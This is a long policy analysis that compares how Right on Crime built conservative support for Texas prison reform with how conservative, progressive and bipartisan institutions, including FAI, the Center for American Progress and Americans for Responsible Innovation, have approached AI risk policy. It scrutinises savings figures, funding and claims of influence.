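Levin wrote that the Justice Center's alternatives "closely mirror our recommendations". He had published a paper on parole the previous November, so the claim was not simply hindsight. But he added that the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews Texas state agencies, had recommended much the same. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009) credited Whitmire, Madden and the Center's own analysis. Madden (2009) told a hearing that the legislature had "worked across party lines".

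Some Texas Republicans had also acted before the foundation had anyone working on the subject. In 2003, Madden's predecessor, Ray Allen, passed a compromise bill on penalties for drug possession, partly because of talks with Scott Henson, an activist at the ACLU of Texas. The documents show that Levin helped conservatives understand and defend a plan that others had also helped develop, but not that the plan would have failed without him. Dagan and Teles thought Levin's biggest contribution came later, outside Texas.

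### The savings and the closed prisons

According to Right on Crime, Texas faced a $2 billion bill for prisons and spent $241 million on alternatives instead. The group says that, as a result, the state closed 11 prisons and saved $4 billion while crime fell to its lowest level since the 1960s. The $241 million is well documented, but the other figures require more caution.

The Justice Center estimated that 17,000 beds by 2012 would cost at least $2 billion. The legislature never received a request for that amount, only one for $523 million for the next two years. Estimates of what Texas saved by not building have grown over time.

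| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Levin, 2007 | About $1 billion | Building two proposed prisons and running them for ten years |
| Texas Public Policy Foundation, 2008 | $1.6 billion | Building and running prisons to meet the projected shortage |
| Levin, 2015 | Over $2 billion | New prisons that taxpayers avoided paying for |
| FreedomWorks, undated | Over $3 billion | Savings from the reforms |
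| Right on Crime, current website | $4 billion | Money that Texas "saved" |

The 2008 figure comes from the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Effective Justice Reforms Postpone Need for New Prisons*, and the $3 billion figure comes from *Savings from prison reforms in Texas top $3 billion*, by FreedomWorks, a conservative advocacy group. All of these figures depend on a forecast of prisons that Texas never built. The Justice Center estimated savings of $443.9 million for the 2008–09 budget, and even that figure was the difference between what the prison agency requested and what it got.

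The reforms did coincide with a sharp change in the forecast. From January 2007 to December 2008, the prison population grew by 529 people, against a projected 5,141. Yet many of the new facilities had not opened by then, because neighbors objected and few contractors bid. Of the 1,400 beds planned in short-term lockups for people who broke probation or parole rules, only 309 were in use. The parole board had meanwhile raised its approval rate from 26% to 31%, which the Justice Center attributed partly to the new treatment places. In its own press release, the foundation also attributed the lower forecast partly to courts convicting fewer new felons than the analysts had expected.

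Texas did close prisons. It closed the 1,000-bed Central Unit in 2011, a step Clarke called unprecedented in *Texas Prison Population Drops but Savings Evaporate*. By early 2020, it had closed eight prisons in nine years and was closing two more, according to iNFOnews. A smaller prison population made the closures possible, but a shortage of guards also contributed. In Texas Tribune's *As the Texas prison population shrinks* (2020), Michele Deitch, a prisons expert at the University of Texas, guessed that staffing had influenced the decision. Texas Tribune's *Texas to shutter three more prisons as units face critical staffing shortages* (2020) linked that December's three closures, two of them temporary, to the shortage and the pandemic. Texas Tribune's *Texas should close prisons and jails with staffing challenges* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Sunset commission was still telling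 the state to close prisons it could not staff, some of which had up to 70% of their guard positions unfilled.

State Policy Network's version is less reliable. The group credits Texas with cutting its prison population by 30,000 from 170,000, but the budget board counted 152,894 prisoners at the start of the 2007 fiscal year. The Texas crime rate had also already fallen by 3.5% between 2004 and 2005, before the reforms. The later figures show that Texas could imprison a smaller share of its people without a visible rise in crime. That was probably enough to reassure a nervous legislator, but it doesn't show that the reforms reduced crime.

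### How the signatories gave cover

The foundation could vouch for Levin in Texas, but few conservatives elsewhere had reason to know him. He first reached a national audience through State Policy Network, which the foundation belonged to. In 2012, he was still the only full-time crime analyst at any of the network's member think tanks, so colleagues in other states called him when prisons came up.

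Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly, connected Right on Crime with conservatives in Washington. He had pushed for harsher sentences until he went to federal prison for about two years in a corruption case. Afterwards he ran Prison Fellowship's policy arm, and in the mid-2000s he began inviting old friends from the conservative movement to lunches about criminal justice. When he heard that Levin was planning a campaign, he offered his contacts and recruited most of its prominent signatories.

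They signed a short statement of principles. Its opening, quoted by Draughn (2010) in *Right on Crime* two days after the launch, identified them as "members of the nation's conservative movement". The sixth principle, in a copy that Right on Crime gave Nevada legislators, is that governments should not use criminal law to "grow government and undermine economic freedom". The statement did not tie anyone to a particular bill, so a former attorney general could sign it without having to defend a clause on probation in a state bill. In 2015, Levin told Congress that the campaign neither endorsed nor opposed legislation.

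Each signatory could reassure a different group of conservatives. Grover Norquist spoke to opponents of taxes, and Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council spoke to religious conservatives. Edwin Meese had been Ronald Reagan's attorney general. Some signatories were also contradicting their earlier positions, which made their support more credible. Newt Gingrich had called for more imprisonment in his 1994 platform, and in 1993 Norquist had urged conservatives to campaign on crime now that the Cold War was over.

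The campaign launched at Norquist's offices at Americans for Tax Reform. About 45 members of the media attended, according to Right on Crime's report of the day, and Levin did a string of radio interviews over the following week. New signatories kept the campaign in the news. When Jeb Bush signed in 2011, Levin said that it "increases the credibility" of the movement, according to Conservative Daily News' *Jeb Bush Signs Right On Crime Statement of Principles*. Perry, who had vetoed the first probation bill, signed after he left office, joining 80 others, according to Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Former Texas Governor Rick Perry Joins Right on Crime Campaign*.

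Nolan told Dagan and Teles that the aim was to create an atmosphere of "total legitimacy" among conservatives. There is some evidence that it worked. Gingrich called the justice system broken in 2011 and then ran for president, and none of his rivals in a vicious Republican primary used the remark against him.

### Why conservatives changed their minds

Dagan and Teles argued in 2012 that politicians had grown too polarized for the usual method of reform, in which experts and moderates work out a compromise and persuade both sides to accept it. Committed partisans ignore information that threatens their identity until someone they recognize as one of their own vouches for it, which Dagan and Teles call "identity vouching". Colson, Nolan and Levin could do this because conservatives already trusted them and their institutions.

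The reformers had also chosen their early issues well. Nolan began with prisoners' religious freedom and then prison rape, which evangelicals could easily see as moral questions. He later turned to helping released prisoners and, eventually, to reducing the prison population. Texas then provided an example that was hard to dismiss as soft on crime. *Prison break*, a 2016 book by Dagan and Teles, treats the change as a lesson in how to pass policy in a polarized country.

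Falling crime is the most obvious rival explanation. Crime had dropped since the early 1990s, and by the 2000s voters worried more about terrorism. In 2015, Dagan and Teles accepted that the drop in crime was necessary for the change but not sufficient. It explains why Republicans could safely reconsider prisons, but not why they did so in conservative language or why Texas acted in 2007 rather than 2002.

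Budget pressure explains less about Texas than people often assume. The state expected a large surplus in 2007, before the recession. The speaker still cared about cost because he disliked spending money on prisons even when Texas had plenty. Texas law also helped, because the agency needed certification from the attorney general and the governor to take more inmates as prisons neared capacity, so politicians could not ignore overcrowding. Budget pressure probably mattered more for the national campaign. Levin was warning about "this budget crisis" weeks before the launch, and the ACLU's *The New Politics of Criminal Justice Reform* (2010) noted that Republicans had just won new majorities in 19 state legislatures, with hundreds of new members committed to cutting spending.

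Outside money and expertise are harder to dismiss. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, funded both Levin's and Nolan's advocacy and many of Madden's speaking trips. The liberal Public Welfare Foundation made grants to the Texas foundation and to Nolan's organization in the late 2000s. Seema Gajwani, who ran Public Welfare's criminal justice program, was happy for them to use different arguments. "That's why we fund them," she said. Dagan and Teles point out that Dunn's money came first, so liberals did not invent the Texas program. But the Justice Center, supported by Pew and the federal government, had been working with Texas policymakers since 2005, so the centrist experts arrived at about the same time as Levin.

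Dagan and Teles's 2015 account is more convincing than their 2012 one because it gives these experts a larger part. They found that none of the leading conservatives specialized in sentencing policy. The conservatives framed the issue and vouched for it, while Pew and the Justice Center supplied data and detailed proposals. The outside funders were open about their support but let the conservatives take the credit. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with the reformers, who had reason to remember their own part as decisive. Neither account systematically compares states with and without trusted conservative advocates.

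They also doubted that others could repeat the success on issues that involve more regulation, taxation or spending, or against a powerful member of the party's coalition. Environmentalists had tried a similar approach with evangelicals on climate change, but leading conservative evangelicals defeated it because they did not want to split from the energy companies. Conservatives could support prison reform by applying their distrust of government to one more agency, but to support mandatory testing of AI models they would have to accept more government. Levin's method may therefore work better for an AI project that starts with military security or limits on the government's own use of AI.

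### The people it produced

Levin is the best example of trusted talent in this history. The foundation hired him as a young generalist, and within two years he was writing detailed papers on parole for legislators. Ten years after his appointment, he testified to a congressional committee on mandatory sentences. In September 2020, he was still at Right on Crime as its chief of policy and innovation, according to Texas Tribune's *Marc Levin*. He then became chief policy counsel at the Council on Criminal Justice, where he helped develop principles that 14 organizations on the left and right accepted, according to Council on Criminal Justice's *Marc Levin*. For a time, he remained a senior adviser to Right on Crime.

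Madden learned the subject in office and then toured other states to explain it. Nolan moved to the American Conservative Union Foundation, which became a partner in the campaign. In 2007, Nolan's friend Michael Hough had gone to run the criminal justice task force at the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative state legislators. The council had promoted mandatory minimum sentences in the 1990s, but Hough, Nolan and Madden got it to distribute model bills based on Pew's proposals.

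Right on Crime has continued since its founder stopped leading it. Brett Tolman, a former U.S. attorney, is now executive director, and the project says it has directors in 15 states and a presence on Capitol Hill. Its website lists 14 analysts, researchers and legal experts, whereas the foundation once had only Levin. When the Senate passed the First Step Act, a federal prison reform law, in 2018, the project's spokesman was John Koufos, then its national director of reentry initiatives.

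There is much less evidence about junior staff. A funder can't tell from a count of analysts how many learned the subject at Right on Crime, or how many a governor or a committee later hired. Several of the best-known people, including Nolan and Tolman, already had a reputation when they joined. Right on Crime was good at finding such people and giving them a common platform, but it is unclear whether it trained many new ones.

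### Bail bonds and the agenda for 2027

By the early 2020s, the project's opponents could blame reform for crime. In the fall of 2022, Professional Bondsmen of Texas, a trade group for the bail bond business, attacked the project in *Right on Crime, Wrong on Crime*. The group criticized Right on Crime for supporting a California ballot measure that reduced some felonies to misdemeanors, and for backing changes in New York and Alaska that legislators later partly reversed. If Right on Crime did support the ballot measure, that would be hard to reconcile with Levin's statement that the campaign did not endorse legislation.

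The bondsmen had money at stake because they earn fees when defendants pay for a bond to get out of jail before trial. For several sessions, the foundation had proposed a risk assessment tool, a formula that helps judges decide whom to release, and the group complained that this would replace bondsmen. The group's main evidence was that 70% or more of defendants missed court in places that had released them without bail, compared with under 10% before. The 70% figure came from one unnamed California county, and a figure of over 80% came from misdemeanor courts in Harris County, Texas. Courts would be right to worry about missed hearings, but these numbers cannot show that ending money bail caused them, because the group did not adjust for differences in who was released.

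The bondsmen attacked only the foundation's pretrial reform work and praised the rest, which gave Republican readers a way to reject the project while still trusting its host. They also accused the foundation of trying to "repackage" risk assessment as conservative after left-leaning groups had withdrawn their support over racial bias. A think tank's reputation does not protect every project it hosts, and a project that shares a policy with the other side can face this charge even when its first donor was a conservative oilman.

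The quarrel continues in the three proposals that the Texas Public Policy Foundation lists under Right on Crime for the legislative session that begins in January 2027. One would put the Department of Insurance in charge of regulating bondsmen, and another would make prosecutors show grand juries any evidence that favors the accused. The third is aimed at "rogue prosecutors" who fail to prosecute serious crimes, and it could send more people to prison. Right on Crime still supports rehabilitation and earlier release for prisoners who earn it, but none of the three proposals would directly keep nonviolent offenders out of prison, which was the aim of Levin's 2007 paper.

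## AI programs inside conservative and progressive institutions

The closest AI equivalent to Marc Levin's center in Texas is a program at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that started in Silicon Valley in 2014 and recently moved its Washington staff to Capitol Hill. FAI started the program in April 2023 as AI Policy and renamed it Super Intelligence Policy on 2 November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, the program's director, economist Samuel Hammond, used "super intelligence" to mean persistent, goal-directed AI agents that outperform human experts in several ways and may soon do so in every field. He called their governance "perhaps the most important policy question of our time".

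Most other established institutions, on the right and the left, came to AI through issues they already cared about, such as families, jobs or corporate power. Their AI work sometimes includes severe risk, but severe risk is rarely the reason for it.

### What FAI's program works on

Hammond listed recent work on cyberattacks, the possibility that AI could break the encryption that protects most online communication, and the danger that untested agents on government systems might have "secret loyalties". The list also included how to define humanoid robots in law and the prospect of manufacturing in orbit.

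The team's research in mid-2026 was similarly mixed. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* described five projects. One was about how a gap in AI capabilities could endanger nuclear deterrence, a severe risk, and another was about surveillance and the concentration of power. The other three were about industrial robots, data centers and China's industrial policy, although the fellow who studied data centers also asked Congress for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

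FAI's scholars take severe risk seriously but don't share the conclusions of many AI safety groups. One fellow argued in a public debate against pausing the development of frontier models. Dean Ball, a senior fellow often quoted in national newspapers, discussed AI systems that automate AI research in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in February 2026. He thought it possible that such automation could lead to something like superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years, and noted that no safety or security standards applied to frontier models. Yet he opposed imposing such standards at the time because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. A Republican staffer could therefore accept everything Ball wrote about the danger without supporting a new regulator.

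### Who pays for FAI

*FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) reports that the Foundation for American Innovation's revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, a preliminary, unaudited figure. This covered all of FAI's work, including energy and telecommunications. Foundations and nonprofits gave 56% of the money, industry and venture capital 31%, and individuals 13%.

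More than 150 donors contributed, with a median gift of $25,000 and an average of $145,000, so the smaller half of the donors gave less than a tenth of the total. The 31% from industry and venture capital comes to roughly $6 million, more than FAI's entire revenue the year before. Several leading AI developers also sponsored its 2025 gala. FAI named some of its foundation donors but none of the companies.

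Among the foundations, Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's network, and the Sarah Scaife Foundation have long funded conservative causes, while the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation more often funds liberal ones.

Funders concerned with AI risk also contributed. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder associated with effective altruism, began supporting FAI in June 2023, two months after FAI launched its AI program. It gave $552,500 for policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety, and a further $423,500 as an "exit grant", a final payment to a group that a funder is about to stop supporting. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $777,000 for FAI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety work. This was general support, which FAI could spend on any of its programs.

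Tallinn's recommended grant was only about 4% of FAI's 2025 revenue. The earlier $552,500 probably mattered more, because it equaled 11% of what FAI raised in 2024. Levin's first donor was a conservative oilman, and liberal foundations came later. FAI can say that its program also existed before Open Philanthropy funded it, but the gap was two months, which is less reassuring because grants take time to arrange.

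### The DNA screening letter

FAI's best-documented work on severe risk is about biological weapons. On 4 June 2026, FAI and the Institute for Progress published an open letter to legislators. Fortune (2026) described FAI as conservative-leaning and the Institute for Progress as nonpartisan.

Scientists can order synthetic DNA online, and for more than two decades they have known how to reconstruct some viruses from it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asked Congress to make suppliers check each order for dangerous sequences, confirm that the customer is legitimate, and keep records. If someone divided a dangerous sequence among several harmless-looking orders, the records would let investigators connect them afterwards. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily.

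The signatories noted that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but called the evidence on present-day risk from AI "genuinely mixed". They also wrote that support for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI, which made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his skepticism about claims for AI.

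Supporting a federal mandate is a departure for FAI, which usually wants fewer rules on technology. The letter also encouraged states to consider their own requirements, although FAI welcomed the Justice Department's decision to intervene in a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI against Colorado's AI law. But the letter goes against its signers' interests less than it appears to, because the mandate would bind companies that sell DNA and require no changes from the AI developers among FAI's sponsors. Executives of DNA companies also signed, but companies that already screen their orders would gain if their competitors had to pay for screening.

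Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, quoted the letter on 24 June when he wrote about biological risks to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Kratsios is a former board member of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), according to the foundation, so Ossoff could have expected its name to help, but he introduced the letter as the work of "researchers and AI company executives" and listed the companies. For his purpose, the chief executives seem to have been more useful messengers than FAI.

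Republicans were interested in biosecurity before the letter appeared. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas had already introduced a bill that would set a framework for producers of synthetic DNA and RNA. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) reported that its senior fellow Josh Wentzel had worked on policy options in the same area, but did not claim that he wrote the bill.

### How much influence FAI has

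In a mid-2026 letter to supporters, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) claimed progress on several AI policies. The White House had created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government their most capable models for a security review up to 30 days before release. CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, giving it agreements with all five leading American developers. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which FAI considered similar in structure to a proposal by Ball.

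These claims show that government policy moved in FAI's direction, but not that FAI caused the change. Its writers used phrases such as "reflects the case" and "in line with", and other people had also called for voluntary testing. FAI has better evidence of influence on energy policy, where a Utah legislator publicly thanked its energy director by name for help with a permitting law. On AI, the most direct contribution FAI reported was technical assistance on a bill against the theft of American AI models, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced unanimously.

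The success with CAISI also looked smaller within weeks. FAI had helped make the case for testing to the administration, which then weakened CAISI, the office responsible for it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed the page describing the three new agreements in May, without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

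FAI credited Ball's arguments in all three cases above. He has since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, though he remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. FAI therefore has less of the expertise behind its best claims, and readers of his later FAI work will know that OpenAI also employs him.

FAI's scholars have publicly disagreed with Republicans. When the Department of War tried to exclude Anthropic from federal contracts on national security grounds, FAI filed a brief supporting the company's request for an emergency stay. Hammond and a colleague called the proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act "a disaster". Both positions required some independence from the administration, but they were also consistent with FAI's usual suspicion of government power and with the interests of AI developers. FAI has also started Frontier Legal Defense to protect AI and other new technologies from what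 it regards as government overreach.

In March 2026, it launched FAI Action, a 501(c)(4) group working on AI and energy. The guest speakers at the launch were Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, and Greg Beard, who runs an energy financing office in the Trump administration. FAI Action's chief executive, Ian Mair, later signed the DNA letter. The new group can campaign for a screening bill after the think tank has made the case for one.

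FAI has done some model testing, as one of three organizations that worked with Anthropic to review how the company's models handle free expression, including political conversations. That review tested for political bias rather than severe risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, so there may be demand for a conservative group that can test for more dangerous abilities. FAI would need more technical staff to meet that demand, and its sponsorship by AI developers would raise another question about independence.

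### Other conservative institutions

In November 2025, the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded in 2021, announced a three-year, $10 million initiative called "Winning the AI Race" (America First Policy Institute, 2025). That is much more than most think tanks have promised for AI. The institute called it the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy, workforce development and technology leadership. FAI's total revenue that year was twice that $10 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable without knowing how much FAI spent on AI.

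The initiative covers four subjects: innovation and manufacturing jobs, human dignity, foreign adversaries, and government efficiency. Under human dignity, the institute grouped protection for children and workers with opposition to "anti-American bias" in AI systems. Work on severe risks could fit under the promise to stop foreign adversaries from using AI to harm Americans, but the listed aims did not include addressing loss of human control.

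The institute named no leader or donor in its announcement. It promised that the initiative's agenda would align with work the Trump administration had begun, so a severe-risk specialist who joined would have good access to Republican officials but little room to contradict them.

The Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and children, came to AI through family policy. In early 2025, both became partners in A Future for the Family, a project that an FAI scholar helped launch. Its founders published a statement of principles for conservative technology policy in the religious magazine *First Things*. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jon Askonas of FAI argued in *National Affairs* that conservatives who want to restore the family need a theory of technological change.

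This departed from the older conservative habit of leaving technology companies alone. The change gives AI safety advocates potential allies, but a social conservative who objects to chatbots for children may not have a view on engineered viruses. Several of these institutions have representatives on the council of the Alliance for a Better Future, a newer conservative group.

American Compass is a conservative institute that focuses on workers and is skeptical of free-market economics. It held an event with FAI on preserving human competence in an age of AI, with speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its executive director, Abigail Ball, also signed the DNA letter. An institution can support one practical measure against a severe risk without building a program on such risks, and that may be enough for a narrow bill that needs conservative endorsements.

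Some prominent conservatives reject Hammond's warnings. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute argued in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us* (2026) that AI "loosed on the world" would have no reason or impulse to harm people. His colleague James Pethokoukis, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a dislike of risk and disruption across the political spectrum. A Republican office that doubts Hammond can therefore find support at a well-established conservative institution.

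Harper's argument about motive would not rebut the DNA letter, because the motive there comes from the person who wants a biological weapon. FAI may have an easier time with conservative skeptics when it discusses misuse than loss of control.

### Progressive institutions

Progressive think tanks had worked on discrimination and corporate power for years before they turned to AI. In April 2023, the Center for American Progress published *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Conner, who ran its technology policy team. Conner wanted Joe Biden to issue an executive order that would put the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice across the government. The blueprint, which the White House had published in 2022, dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation. Conner also asked for a plan for job losses.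 In a small part of the proposal, he addressed severe risk by asking for preparations against AI systems that might threaten public safety.

The executive order Biden signed that October covered discrimination and workers, and it also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests. The center could fairly say it had asked for an order, but the White House had many other advisers, so this is no stronger evidence of influence than FAI's claims about the voluntary testing scheme. In 2024, the center and Governing for Impact, a progressive legal group, published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a guide to the powers that labor, housing, education and financial regulators already had. Most of the guide concerned harms those regulators knew how to handle.

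Labor-linked groups began with AI's effects on work. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, set up a Technology Institute in 2021. In December 2023, it formed a partnership with Microsoft to give workers a say in how the company develops AI. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive economic think tank, published a report in 2025 on how AI changes the work of government employees. These projects can produce advisers whom Democrats trust on AI and jobs, but understanding scheduling software does not necessarily qualify someone to judge a test of whether an AI model could help build a biological weapon.

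Under Biden, some of the Democrats' work on severe AI risk took place inside the government, at the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration reorganized the institute and renamed it CAISI. A party that loses the White House can no longer rely on a government office to help its legislators the way a friendly think tank can.

The signatures on the DNA letter are limited evidence of how the field looked in 2026. Former Democratic appointees signed, including Christine Wormuth, Biden's secretary of the army, but nobody signed on behalf of the Center for American Progress, the Roosevelt Institute or the AFL-CIO. The organizers may not have asked them, and an institution can work on severe risk without signing a particular letter. The Center for American Progress's proposals had begun to address severe risk by 2023, but those papers do not amount to a dedicated program like FAI's, and they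 are too old to show whether anyone on the left has built one since.

Concern about corporate power could lead a progressive institution to work on severe AI risk. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Emma Hatheway (2026) made an argument that such an institution could use. Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, she wrote, and most of the people able to evaluate the strongest models work for the companies that build them. Drug companies must run clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules, while AI companies largely decide for themselves whether their systems are safe. She objected to a federal review that companies would help design and that might have no power to block a release.

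Someone who fears AI-enabled weapons could support the same independent testing. Ball wanted to avoid this approach, which he called an "FDA for AI". The two agree that government should look at AI models before release but disagree about whether companies should be free to refuse.

### Why most of the programs look alike

| Institution | Lead on AI | Money | Severe risk in its AI work | Use by officials | Departure from its usual line |
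|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Samuel Hammond | About $20 million in 2025 for all programs | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, nuclear deterrence | Ossoff quoted the DNA letter | Asked for a federal mandate on DNA suppliers |
| America First Policy Institute | – | $10 million over three years | Foreign adversaries | – | None at launch |
| Heritage and Institute for Family Studies | Michael Toscano, for the family institute | – | None in the joint family project | – | More critical of technology companies |
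| American Compass | – | – | Director signed the DNA letter | – | Supported one mandate |
| Center for American Progress | Adam Conner, in 2023 | – | One item in a longer list | Biden issued an order like the one it sought | None |
| AFL-CIO | Its Technology Institute | – | None in the Microsoft partnership | – | Cooperated with a large employer |

*A dash marks a detail missing from the publications discussed above.*

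FAI is the only institution in the table where severe risk is close to the center of the program, and even that program grew partly from existing staff and expertise. FAI already specialized in technology, and Hammond was already its economist, when funders concerned with AI risk helped it do more. At the other institutions, concerns about AI came from staff who knew about families, unions or regulatory agencies and asked how AI would affect them.

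Because of this history, the institutions mean different things by "bias" in AI. The Center for American Progress usually means discrimination against people looking for a job or a home, while the America First Policy Institute means hostility to America. Colorado's AI law, which FAI wanted the courts to block, was meant to prevent discrimination. A specialist in severe AI risks at any of these institutions may have to take a position on bias before anyone asks about weapons.

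Each side also finds some remedies easier to accept than others. FAI can recommend government tests if they are voluntary, or mandatory screening if it applies to DNA suppliers. A progressive institution would have less trouble recommending mandatory tests. Getting access to AI companies' newest models may be harder for it, because specialists need the companies' cooperation to study them, and colleagues who worry about corporate power could see that cooperation as a conflict of interest.

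For a funder, the practical difference is whether a new specialist would have colleagues who work on the same subject. A specialist in biological weapons would have them at FAI, and would have to persuade Republicans outside the organization. At an institution with only a family or labor program, the specialist would first have to persuade its own staff.

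## How a standalone bipartisan organization gains standing

When Marc Levin told Texas legislators that he worked for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, they already knew its reputation. The founder of a standalone bipartisan organization has to build a reputation with both parties from scratch. She needs donors who will fund her before she has results, and senior staff who will leave secure jobs for an employer that might close. She also has to give officials a reason to call her, because Republicans can already call the Heritage Foundation and Democrats can call the Center for American Progress.

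Founders usually begin by relying on the reputations of retired politicians from each party. They balance their boards between the parties, look for a conservative co-signer when a liberal signs a letter, and sometimes publish rules about which donors they refuse.

### Four former Senate leaders

The Bipartisan Policy Center grew out of the National Commission on Energy Policy, which began work in 2002. According to the center's *Democracy depends on bipartisanship*, the commission's success led to plans for something larger, and in 2007 Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole and Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell founded the center. About five years of work preceded the founding, as with Right on Crime.

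The founders' reputations gave the Bipartisan Policy Center access that policy analysts would have needed many years to earn. It has since become a large organization. *Bipartisan Policy Center*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, cites a tax filing that shows revenue of $31.2 million in 2023, about 50% more than the Foundation for American Innovation raised in 2025. The center spent $36.4 million in 2023, so even an established bipartisan group can run a deficit.

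The center faced questions about its donors even though it had leaders from both parties. *The Bipartisan Policy Center's Two Party System* (2008), in Harper's magazine, reported that donors who gave $25,000 would get VIP tickets and could display their brand at an event during each party's convention. The center's board included the chairman of the energy company Exelon and a retired chief executive of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. The article is a polemic, but the price and venues it gives are specific enough to take seriously.

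*Critics question the impartiality of nonprofit* (DePillis, 2013), published in the Washington Post, described the critics' central allegation that the word "bipartisan" hid the division that mattered in Washington, which was between people who could pay for reports and people who could not. An AI organization with a board split evenly between the parties would face the same charge if AI companies funded it.

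### A bipartisan commission with a conservative host

A bipartisan body can also have a host organization, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has had more than one. It began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which assessed the country's readiness for biological attacks and natural epidemics. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, co-hosted the first meeting that December. Hudson's *Bipartisan panel to produce study on American preparedness for biological threats* (2014) named the co-chairs as Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first secretary of homeland security, and Joe Lieberman, the Democratic nominee for vice president in 2000, who later sat in the Senate as an independent. Daschle also served on the panel.

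Hudson kept the panel's accounts, and its president, Kenneth Weinstein, said in Hudson Institute's *Groundbreaking study examines national biodefense vulnerabilities* that the idea for a national commission came from Hudson's belief that the government was neglecting bioterrorism. Two people from Hudson, including Tevi Troy, the historian of think tanks, served as ex officio members. Yet when John Brennan, Barack Obama's CIA director, praised the panel's report in a 2016 speech, he called it bipartisan and credited Lieberman and Ridge without mentioning Hudson.

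Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* (2016) explains why the funder decided to give the panel another $1.3 million. It had already paid half the $600,000 cost of the panel's first phase. The budget for the second phase set aside 49% for staff salaries, 17% for honoraria to panel members and 9% for policy support. The panel therefore planned to spend almost twice as much on honoraria as on policy support, which gives founders some idea of what it costs to gain standing through well-known members.

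The commission's funding has passed through several organizations. Open Philanthropy paid the 2016 grant through the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. Hudson was the commission's fiscal sponsor by the time its director testified to a House committee (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2023), and still was when the commission published *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024). The commission's *Support Us* page now names the charity New Venture Fund as its sponsor. In September 2025, the commission became an initiative inside the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025).

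The commission kept its director, Asha George, and a co-chair from each side through these moves. After Lieberman died in 2024, Donna Shalala, Bill Clinton's former health secretary, took over as Ridge's co-chair. Right on Crime would find it much harder to leave the Texas Public Policy Foundation, because conservatives trusted it partly because they trusted the foundation. An AI group could save a year of paperwork, without being tied to one party, if a host handled its money and the group kept its own name and leaders.

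The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has also taken money from companies with an interest in its subject. Its *Sponsors / Donors* page lists Bavarian Nordic, which makes a smallpox vaccine, as a current donor and several other medical companies as past donors. The commission has published work on smallpox readiness. It may have based its conclusions on the evidence, but a staffer who noticed the donor could reasonably discount them.

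### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) started in late 2023 with less famous founders. Brad Carson, its president, had represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat and later served as under secretary of the Army. Eric Gastfriend, its executive director, is a technology entrepreneur and an effective altruist. They provided the initial funding themselves, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*, which covered the group's public launch in March 2024.

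ARI gave officials a reason to contact it by adapting rules from industries they already knew. It proposed a board to oversee AI audits, like the one Congress created for audits of company accounts, and a database of AI incidents, like the databases used in cybersecurity. Cloud computing companies would have to know who was renting their machines to train AI models, just as banks must know their customers. ARI also called for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A staffer who had worked on banking could understand these ideas without learning how an AI model works.

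Axios also reported that ARI was building on Joe Biden's executive order on AI. This connection may have helped ARI in Democratic offices in 2024, but it became a liability with Republicans after Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The group's early staff leaned the same way. Doug Calidas, whom ARI chose to deal with Congress and federal agencies, had been chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin and chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats at the time. Carson said that Republicans and libertarians on the board helped show that the approach had support across the political spectrum. The advisory board included Diane Rinaldo, who ran the government's telecommunications agency for part of Trump's first term. Advisory board members publicly associate themselves with a group, but a Republican office will deal mostly with the person the group sends to meetings.

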